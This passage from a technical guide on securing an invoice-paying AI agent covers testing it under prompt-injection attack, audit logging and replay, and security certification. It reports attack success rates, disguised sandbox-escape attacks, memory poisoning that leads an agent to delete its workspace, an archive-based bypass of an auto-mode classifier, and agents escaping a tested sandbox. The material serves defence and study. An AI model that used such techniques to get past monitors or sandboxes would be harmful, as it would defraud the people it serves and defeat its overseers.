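They also exclude an agent that misuses permissions it was granted. The invoice assistant is allowed to pay suppliers, so if a forged email raises an invoice to the full amount of the open order, paying it is still within the assistant's permissions. Signed records would later show which agent made the payment, but not whether the company owed the money.

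For a single company with four tools, a global registry would add more assumptions than it removes. The company can get the one-way ordering more simply. The payment service relies on the register and its own log, the register relies on two employees and a phone number from an independent source, and neither relies on the orchestrator. The rule on replies still depends on the orchestrator's labels, so the reviewer must recheck the claim about leaks whenever someone adds a tool or changes the code that tracks the labels.

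## Testing the assembled agent under attack

So far the company has checked the invoice assistant only by reading its code, rules and settings and working out how they combine. A test runs the whole agent and records what reaches the bank and the mail server. It can expose mistakes that all the reviewers missed, especially in how two parts interact.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model describes a classifier that blocks risky cybersecurity requests before they reach the model and passes them to an older one, Opus 4.8. In a coding test under attack, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful injections came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so these figures don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. A reviewer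 could have approved the classifier and the new model separately and missed the weakness in the handover.

### Designing the test

For a realistic test, the company copies the whole agent and connects it to a stand-in bank and mail server, which record requests without acting on them. It fills the register with invented suppliers and gives each one a distinctive price, such as €38.17, so that leaks are easy to find. An attack succeeds if a payment to an unregistered account reaches the stand-in bank, or if merchant B's price reaches merchant A, regardless of what the model reports.

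The tester records the exact version of the model, orchestrator, rules and settings, because a change to any of them can change the result. The security firm Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first, because a default setting had changed. Suppliers of hosted models can also change them without notice.

**Adaptive attackers.** A fixed list of known attacks shows only that the agent resists those attacks. Gray Swan trains an attacking program called Shade, which refines its attacks by trial and error. Anthropic reports results for two versions of it on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each:

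| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with a scanner checking tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe until Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a stress test because the attacker was trained on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. But someone attacking an invoice assistant could rent the same model, build their own copy of the assistant and practise on it.

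The tester should also keep some attacks secret from the developers. Apollo Research did this when it tested the classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo had shared, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

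A model can respond differently to the same email on different days, so the tester runs each case several times. The tester reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

An agent that refuses every request will pass any attack test. The company should therefore also run a few hundred genuine invoices through the same versions of the assistant and count those it fails to pay, pays wrongly or refers to a person unnecessarily.

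A resistant model makes the other parts hard to test. If it obeys one hostile email in a thousand, 3,000 emails will send only about three fraudulent requests to the account check. The tester should also bypass the model and send hostile requests straight to the orchestrator, as if the model had already failed. These tests don't need the model to run, so the company can run millions of them, with malformed account numbers, repeated approvals and simultaneous payments.

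### The separation-of-duties study

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a separated agent in this second way. The design puts four roles between the agent and a Windows computer. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor checks the log on a schedule. The code is 1,635 lines of Python with 17 policy rules.

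Actions reach the gate either as shell commands or as structured records that contain the operation and the full file paths. The gate can check a structured record without interpreting shell syntax. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once. Jing assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent proposes but can't change the gate, the rules or the log.

The benchmark has 313 cases, which Jing fixed before evaluating any version of the system:

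- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions, such as deleting protected files
- 122 disguised attacks, such as a forbidden file path written in an unusual form
- 31 attempts to alter an approved action, or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, to check that the system then refuses to act

The main results cover 117 of the disguised attacks, because the other five contain commands that Windows cannot run. Jing counts a request for human approval as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent may approve its own requests.

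| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads shell commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a file check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another version, which accepted only structured records, permitted 22.2%, but only 18 of the attacks could be written as such records. The file check made no difference to disguised attacks because it has a different purpose, but it raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

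The gate and its rules still let through almost a third of the disguised attacks, and the sandbox stopped most of those. However, the figures in the last row come from a behavioural model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would do. It first predicted that the sandbox would refuse 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing found that five of these only read files, which the real sandbox allows, and corrected the figure to six. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from 5% to 22%. Jing traces the remaining refusals to the gate allowing the agent to write in its workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory.

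Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those took effect. That rate of 7.6% is close to the 7.7% the behavioural model had predicted, but none of the five attacks it predicted would succeed among the 94 was among the five that did. The prediction and the real result agreed in the other 84 cases, where the attack had no effect.

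In one of the five real successes, the agent escaped the sandbox by deleting a file outside its workspace, on another drive. The behavioural model was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it, but the real sandbox blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the workspace's own drive. In three others, the agent deleted files inside the workspace. The fifth was hard to interpret because the agent's own work had left files behind.

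Better evidence for the sandbox comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without it. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that took effect without it, and no attack took effect only when the sandbox was in place.

For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval for anything dangerous, and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. By majority answer, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model's five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

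These results make the models look worse than they were, because the scoring counts "ask a person" as permission even though the prompt told them to ask. GPT-6 Astra asked in about a third of all its calls. On ordinary tasks, the same scoring hides how often the models asked for confirmation. They appeared to refuse almost nothing, but DeepSeek asked in 62.7% of calls. With an attentive person answering, fewer attacks would succeed than the results show, and there would be many more interruptions.

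The benchmark also exposed four programming faults that design review had missed. One let the agent get a file approved, replace its contents and run it, which deleted a decoy file in two of seven tests. Another let the agent reuse an approval. A third made the gate fail on two kinds of request and refuse them, so the refusals looked like extra caution. The fourth lost log entries. Jing is the paper's only author and presumably reviewed the design too, so an outside reviewer might have caught some of these faults.

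The testing went wrong several times. Some attacks never reached the agent and one script never ran, yet each mistake at first produced a believable figure. A tester can catch these mistakes by confirming that the attacks succeed when the defences are off. That check needs a copy of the system, because two of Jing's attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

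### How well current models resist

Some models now resist so many attacks that a company might wonder whether it needs defenses outside the model. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for an earlier model: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

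Gray Swan has since built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from its public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. These figures date from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

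If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 100, this gives 9.5%, well above the 5–6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7. The two figures can differ for several reasons.

Rounding alone could explain the gap. A rate reported as 0.1% might be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the formula then gives a result between 4.9% and 13.9%.

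Attack success rates also differ between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 1.25% of the time in 8% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken only 5.7% of them, because most attempts went into scenarios that can't be broken. For the same average, repeated attempts always break fewer scenarios when success rates are uneven than when they are equal.

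An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the result could also be higher than the formula's.

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. The company therefore can't calculate its risk over a year from a single-attempt rate, and has to test with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

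The attack success rate also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Whether a robust model is enough

Willison reports that no attack got past auto mode in one test. Anthropic also compared its classifier with people. It showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers normally do.

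Rules outside the model also make agents less useful. Jing's sandbox interfered with ordinary tasks, and CaMeL completed far fewer banking tasks with its policy checks on.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that permission to act should not depend on them. Models are unpredictable, and they may misjudge what the user authorised because instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than one might expect, because attackers can develop attacks against each model separately and combine them to get past both.

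Newer models aren't always more resistant to attack. Against the earlier version of Shade, Sonnet 5 did far better than Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so upgrading the model can weaken a claim that relies on its resistance.

But ordinary code outside the model can still be unsafe. Jing's gate without the sandbox permitted 30.8% of disguised attacks, and an attacker who finds a gap in fixed rules can use it every time. For an agent with a general-purpose shell, a robust model may well prevent more harm than a list of forbidden commands. The argument for independent authorisation is most convincing when the rule is short and exact, such as "pay only registered accounts".

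### What a clean result supports

Suppose the company sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each had an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A 1% bound is still weak for payments, because an assistant that receives 100 hostile emails a month could make one fraudulent payment a month and still be consistent with the test results.

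Testers learn less from repeating an attack than from trying a new one, because runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. In the auto mode test, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Counting by scenario, this result supports 95% confidence that an attacker given ten attempts at each would break fewer than about 4.1% of similar scenarios. The lower bound of 0.42% per attempt would hold only if all 720 attempts were independent.

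Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic published the result on August 7, 2026, and on August 26 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a different kind of attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) explains that this attack gets the agent to unpack an archive and run an innocent-looking program, which loads a hostile file from the archive. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code.

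Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three in five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above the bounds from the clean test. The earlier test was correct about the attacks it included, but this attack was not among them.

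A test can be unrepresentative even with many attackers. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked, which would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate if the emails were independent. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made the assistant more likely to treat the emails that followed as attacks. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise. An invoice assistant that receives one forged invoice among 300 genuine ones gets no such warning, so the company should mix its test attacks into ordinary mail and start each run with a clean memory.

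If the company proves that its payment service sends money only to accounts in the register, the result covers every request that any model could make, including requests caused by attacks the tester didn't think of. The proof still depends on the assumptions already listed for the payment service, and on the running program being the same as the one in the proof. For example, a proof based on Jing's behavioural model would have shown that the agent couldn't delete files outside its workspace, but the real sandbox would still have let it delete one.

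The company can test these assumptions by trying to reach the bank from inside the agent's environment without going through the payment service, and by trying to edit the register with the agent's credentials. A single success would disprove an assumption. The payment claim doesn't rely on the model, so these attacks are a better use of the tester's time than sending the model another thousand emails.

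## Auditing the code before release and the records after a run

Testing the assembled assistant covers only the attacks that someone thought to run. An auditor can also search the code for ways around the checks before release, and examine the assistant's records once it is paying real invoices. Separation should help with both, because the parts that enforce the rules are ordinary code that tools can search, and every payment goes through one service that can log it.

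### Searching the code for attack paths

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a system that automates much of the search. AgentLens works in six steps:

1. It parses the agent's code and configuration into a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and calls to the model, and the edges show which components call each other or exchange data.
2. It marks components that may be weak, using public reports of flaws in similar software and a scan by Claude Code with ten sets of detection rules.
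3. It adds the agent's safeguards, including permission checks, approval prompts and warnings in the model's instructions.
4. It lists paths from places where an attacker can write, such as an uploaded file, to dangerous operations, such as running a command.
5. For each path, a model writes an attack disguised as ordinary work and spreads it over as many as five messages.
6. It runs the agent with its safeguards on and checks for violations that the researchers defined in advance. Security experts then review the findings.

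Lv and colleagues tried this on five open-source software engineering agents:

| Agent | Lines of code | Components marked as weak | Attack paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |

Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes. Running the attacks also ruled out many false alarms. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while none of the findings from a tool that only reads code was valid. That tool had reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials.

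Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so Lv and colleagues estimated how many AgentLens misses by testing it on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15 of the 20 and raised no false alarms. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. These flaws may have been in the training data of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, but on its own the model found at most two in any of three attempts.

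Some of the confirmed vulnerabilities are plain coding faults. Roo-Code, for example, accepted patches to files outside the project folder. Others depend on how the model reacts to what it reads. In one, poisoned comments in a code repository misled the model. Aider's vulnerability has elements of both. A project's README file presented an internal cloud address as documentation, and Aider fetched it without checking where it led. But the user's message in the test also asked for that address, and Aider fetches an address only after the user confirms.

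The other 26 of the 70 paths produced no confirmed violation. An auditor who treats the model as untrusted should find out why each attack failed. The path is closed if ordinary code blocked the attack, but if the model merely ignored it, the same attack could still work on a different model.

For the invoice assistant, the auditor would look for any path from the mailbox to the bank that skips the account check. The search can find such a path, but a tool that misses a quarter of known flaws can't prove that none exists.

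### What the orchestrator should record

Most agent logs contain the model's prompts and the tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that this leaves out the places where things go wrong. The two Google engineers want the harness to write a record whenever information moves, for example when a web page enters the model's input, a summary replaces older messages or the agent saves something to memory. For the invoice assistant, the records should include:

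- **versions** of the model, orchestrator, rules and settings;
- **inputs**, meaning each email and register entry, with its source and provenance label;
- **proposals**, exactly as the model produced them;
- **decisions**, with the rule and data behind each one, and any approval and how often the agent has used it;
- **results**, such as the bank's answer.

Ordinary code has to write the records of a run, because a model may misreport what it read or did. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. If the model claims that a search returned five results but the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't write to it, or an injected instruction could cause the agent to erase the evidence.

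A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each record's fingerprint includes the previous one:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *recordᵢ*).

Changing an old record therefore changes every fingerprint after it. But someone who controls the whole log can delete it or compute a new chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, deals with this by regularly signing the latest fingerprint or depositing it with a separate service. If the company deposited the fingerprint only once an hour, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of records unnoticed, so the payment service should deposit it after each payment.

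The deposit also protects the auditor against the company. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that mainstream tracing products assume a cooperative operator, which is fine for debugging but not for an outside audit. No chain can reveal an event that nobody logged, so the auditor should compare the payment log with the bank's statement.

### One payment in the log

A log of the paper merchant's €4,200 invoice might look like this, leaving out the fingerprints:

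```
1  09:14:02  orchestrator     start: model build 0912, orchestrator 3.2,
                              rules 18
2  09:14:03  mail service     email 881, untrusted, copy kept
3  09:14:08  register         paper merchant, entry version 9:
                              account ..4471
4  09:14:15  orchestrator     model proposed
                              make_payment(..4471, €4,200, INV-2093)
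                              after reading records 2 and 3
5  09:14:15  payment service  allowed: account matches entry version 9,
                              €4,200 is within the €5,000 still open,
                              INV-2093 not paid before
6  09:14:16  payment service  bank accepted, bank reference 77A1
```

| Auditor's question | What the log provides |
|---|---|
| Did the money go to the registered account? | Yes, from records 3, 5 and 6 |
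| Which rules applied? | Version 18, from record 1 |
| Could the email have influenced the payment? | Yes, because the model had read it by record 4 |
| Was the register entry correct? | Only the version number, which leads to the employees who confirmed it |
| Did the company owe €4,200? | No answer without the order and delivery records |
| Why did the model propose this payment? | What it had read, but not its reasons |

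### Agent-BOM and the movement of meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, consider the question of reasons central. An agent may delete a file because its user asked or because a poisoned document persuaded it, and an ordinary system log would look the same in both cases. They argue that an audit has to follow how meaning moves from one step to the next, from an outside text into the agent's goal, its reasoning and finally its action. They list six questions that the records should answer:

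1. Where did the risk enter the system?
2. How did it develop as the agent worked?
3. Did it persist, for example in memory?
4. Did it spread to other agents?
5. Why did the agent take the dangerous action?
6. What harm actually resulted?

Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials that lists a product's components, is a graph with two layers. The first holds lasting components such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and the second holds what happened during a run, including goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges connect the layers, for example linking an action to the tool it called, and attributes record details such as whether a source was trusted. An audit rule starts at one point in the graph, traces backwards to a source and forwards to an effect, and checks whether the path meets the conditions for a violation.

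In one test, an attacker sent the agent a message containing a command to delete the agent's workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to long-term memory, then retrieved it in a later session and ran the command. The audit traced the command's text back through the memory entry to the attacker's message and confirmed that the workspace was gone.

Li and colleagues reconstructed this attack and three others in OpenClaw, together covering the ten risks for agents listed by the security nonprofit OWASP. This shows that the graph can represent such attacks. It is weak evidence of how well the method would find unknown ones, because the researchers staged the attacks, wrote the rules, and tested no ordinary runs that could have produced false alarms. The method also assumes nobody has tampered with the records and that the harness captured every relevant step.

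Some items in the graph are also stronger evidence than others. The harness can observe that the agent read a memory entry. A "reasoning" node contains the model's stated reasons, which may not be what caused its action, and Li and colleagues don't claim to verify them. An auditor can use these reasons as leads but should base findings on which text reached the model and what happened next.

### Editing an agent's persona without disturbing the audit

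Audit records must also refer to something stable, which is difficult when staff keep editing the agent's instructions. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) considers organisations that want to change an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) freely while keeping a strict record of its actions. In an ordinary agent, the persona and the text that governs actions are in the same prompt, so the organisation can't reliably distinguish a change of tone from a change in what the agent will do. It then has to review every edit or accept a less reliable audit.

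Xi's design puts the persona in a loosely governed area that handles conversation, and runs fixed procedures in a strictly governed area that has no persona. The only connection between them accepts structured work orders, checks approvals and logs each crossing. Progress summaries can return to the conversation, but documents stay in the strict area unless a filter has masked their sensitive contents. The audit records refer to the agent's name, role and permitted procedures, which staff can't edit freely.

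Xi tested the design in a pilot system for financial firms, using an agent that drafts investment memos. Five edits to the persona, including one that told the agent to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log, triggered no new review of the strict area. Xi presents this as a check that the mechanism was in place, since the edits could not reach that area. The approvals and the structure of the steps were the same in runs before and after an edit. The wording of the agent's requests changed, but it varied just as much between runs with an unchanged persona. Four models gave this result, and a fifth never finished the task.

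Xi also probed an older version, built before the separation. Editing the persona didn't affect its procedure either, but only because no programmer had connected the two. When Xi connected them, the output changed in both runs on each of two models. The old version was therefore isolated "by omission", and a later code change could have removed the isolation without anyone noticing.

Xi repeated the experiment with a simplified coding agent and five models. The steps stayed the same in all 25 rounds with the separation in place and changed in all 25 when the persona could reach them. Xi acknowledges that the result with the separation in place only confirms how the code was built. The checks at the crossing took less than 0.2% of the running time. In a separate attack test, two simultaneous submissions of one approval could both succeed, and Xi then fixed this flaw.

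The evidence comes from one pilot, run by its own developers, and one controlled experiment on a simplified agent. Neither compared the design with an ordinary agent that keeps persona and execution together. The records also don't yet show which version of the persona was active. For the invoice assistant, the design would let clerks adjust the tone of replies without a new audit of the payment service. A bad edit to the tone instructions could still harm the replies, because the model that writes them has to read those instructions.

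Xi also found that a model's name is not enough for an audit record. In September 2026 a provider retired the weights of one of the study's models and began sending requests for that name to a successor. The record should therefore include the identifier of the model that answered, if the provider supplies one.

### Replaying a run

An auditor may want to rerun a disputed decision, which works well for the ordinary code. *PACE* (2026) describes a replay that feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back into the orchestrator and succeeds only if every policy decision matches the original. For the €4,200 payment, the auditor would run version 18 of the rules on the proposal in record 4, using the register and payment log as they stood that morning, and should get the decision in record 5. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash of the entire request, so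 its replay reuses a response only if the request is identical.

A hosted model can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how the server groups requests. Hosted models also change over time, so the recorder described in *NovaFabric* (2026) does not guarantee exact replay of calls to them.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. The model is old, and these figures also depend on the number of repeats. If each run independently gives one answer with 90% probability and another with 10%, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%.

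A company that runs its own model can reproduce its output more closely. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments that reproduced over 98% of the tokens with fixed settings, and others that reproduced the output exactly on fixed types of graphics processor.

Repetition can even help to explain a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer service agent that grants a refund because of an injected message. The method keeps the run as recorded up to some step, has the model redo that step many times, and lets each new run continue to its end. If *k* is the step, this estimates

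P(refund | the model redoes step *k*).

Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so early steps can look important when they aren't. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes the outcome. In the example, that is the decision to refund, which comes before the call to the refund tool. Shah has validated the method on small artificial systems with known causes. On a real agent, the method needs simulated tools so that replays don't send more money. If the provider has replaced last month's model, the auditor can learn little about it from replays.

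A stored prompt may also be incomplete evidence, because some servers keep a model's internal state between requests. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which state left over from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Recording which saved state the server used would show when this happens. If the provider hides that information, the orchestrator can resend the full prompt without the saved state after cancelling a step.

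### When every call was permitted

An agent's log may not show that the agent was manipulated. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore prefers to have a small, fast classifier inspect tool results before the model reads them, though this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

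Anthropic's warning is right about logs that contain only calls. If the orchestrator also keeps what the model had read, the poisoned text is still there for an auditor to find. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs, half of them with faults of six kinds, such as a reused approval or a memory that had lost its source. They compared two of the logs on how many faults each exposed:

| Log | Faults detected | False alarms |
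|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Full records of information moving between steps | 98.3% | 0% |

The 16.7% equals 20 of the 120 faults, and there were 20 faults of each kind. The percentages therefore reflect the researchers' choice of faults more than how often real logs fail. Removing fields from the full records gave a more useful result. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the researchers could trace 48.3% of faults to the right step, down from 98.3%.

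An attacker may try to forge those links. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line, made to look like a statement of where some text came from, caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to ignore such statements and link each result to the call that returned it.

Better records don't settle every case. If a forged email causes an overpayment, for example, the log will contain a permitted payment and the email that prompted it. The auditor needs the merchant's own statement of account to discover that the email was false.

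### Causes that are weeks old

Memory makes an investigation harder because the agent may read the harmful text in one session and act on it in another. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the agent acts on a poisoned memory after 40, the auditor can find the memory but not the email it came from. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the source messages for as long as the memory exists and linking each memory to its source.

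The links have to survive when the agent merges its memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. For example, a supplier's request could turn into a standing instruction. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Anthropic also expects agents to need classifiers that check saved content at the start of each session.

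Keeping messages longer can conflict with privacy rules or a company's deletion policy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the operator can erase the encrypted contents without invalidating the hash chain, because the chain covers fingerprints and decisions, not the contents. The log remains proof that a decision took place, but the auditor can no longer read the message behind it. The company should therefore delete a memory before, or together with, the message it came from.

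The invoice assistant has no memory of its own, but a false entry in the supplier register can cause delayed harm in the same way. A fraudulent account entered in March may receive its first payment in June. The register should keep every old version of an entry, the names of the two employees who confirmed it and the phone number they called.

### Isolation that hides the agent

Companies install endpoint detection software to watch their computers for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also keeps this software from monitoring activity inside it, because the whole virtual machine looks like a single opaque process from the outside. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic to explain this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at Armadin raised a similar concern about putting virtual machines on the computers of nontechnical staff.

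Anthropic first offered administrators event logs to retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this is not live monitoring. According to an earlier help page, Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, through which companies collect records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced transcripts of each session, with prompts, responses, tool activity, user identities and times. The beta didn't cover some sessions, including those in Claude Code on the web and those run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

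The system sends event logs only after an administrator sets a destination for them. Anthropic advises companies to turn on recording before staff get access, because they can't fill gaps in the record later. A transcript can't fully replace endpoint software, because it can show that the agent started a program but not necessarily what the program did next.

Companies can monitor some things from outside the virtual machine. Elastic's detection rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* raises an alert when something changes the files the virtual machine starts from. An attacker who altered those files could run code where the computer's security software can't inspect it by default.

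The invoice company has less need to see inside its agent's environment, because payments and replies go out through services that keep their own logs. But those logs won't show a malicious attachment taking over the program that reads it. The company should keep the original attachments outside the environment, so that an investigator can later open a suspicious one in a sandbox built to observe its behavior.

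## Certifying an agent and deciding when to certify again

Suppose the company's bank offers to raise the limit on automatic payments if an outside laboratory certifies that the invoice assistant pays only registered accounts. The bank won't read the code or the test results, so it needs the laboratory to state exactly what it examined. The company will also keep changing the assistant after certification, so someone has to decide which changes require certifying it again.

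### What a certificate covers

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of hardware and software, has rules for certifying a product and for deciding when to certify it again. The vendor writes a security target, a document that defines the product and lists its security requirements, the threats it faces and the assumptions about its surroundings. The certificate applies only to the versions and configurations in that document. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a certificate for version 1.0, which doesn't cover version 1.0.1.

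A security target for the payment claim could be short:

- Target: version 2.4 of the payment service, and the settings that isolate it and the supplier register.
- Claim: no payment goes to an account outside the register.
- Attacker: anyone who can email the company, and the model, which may request anything.
- Assumptions: two employees confirm each register entry with the real supplier, and nothing else holds the bank credential.

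The model counts as part of the attacker, not the target, so the certificate doesn't depend on the model's version. Vendors may define their own requirements under the Common Criteria (Aviation Today, *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated*, 2020), so the company could in principle apply for this certificate today. It would cover ordinary software facing an unusual attacker, but not whether the assistant pays the right supplier or leaks a price in a reply.

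Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels the laboratory sees more of the design and tests the product against a more capable attacker. EAL7 requires formal verification, which is practical only for products with a narrow security function. A service that compares account numbers might qualify, but a harness with hundreds of thousands of lines of code almost certainly wouldn't.

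### Combining certified parts

The payment service and the operating system it runs on could each have a certificate. Common Criteria acknowledges that separate certificates give no formal assurance about how the two interact, or about weaknesses that arise from combining them. It offers two ways to provide that assurance.

In composed evaluation, the laboratory starts from the results of the two earlier evaluations. It tests the operating-system functions that the payment service relies on and looks for new weaknesses in the combination. It doesn't need all the evidence behind the operating system's certificate, which helps if that vendor won't share it. But an evaluator who sees less of the design can't analyse its weaknesses as rigorously, so the standard limits how strong an attacker the result can cover:

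| Attacker the product resists | Single product | Composed product |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | EAL2, EAL3 | Package CAP-B |
| Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 | Package CAP-C |
| Moderate | EAL5 | None |
| High | EAL6, EAL7 | None |

Composite evaluation gives the laboratory more information, including a report on the operating system's own evaluation. The laboratory checks that the two security targets are consistent and that the payment service follows the operating system's security guidance. According to atsec (2024), a company that evaluates products, it also checks that the evaluated version of the payment service runs on the evaluated version of the operating system. Finally, it tests the combined product and looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit in the environment where the product will run.

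The limit on composed products is a serious problem for agents, because the model counts as one of the attackers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. An evaluator would probably have to rate such a model's attack potential above Enhanced-Basic, and no composed package covers that level, however highly the separate parts are rated.

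### Incremental approval in aircraft

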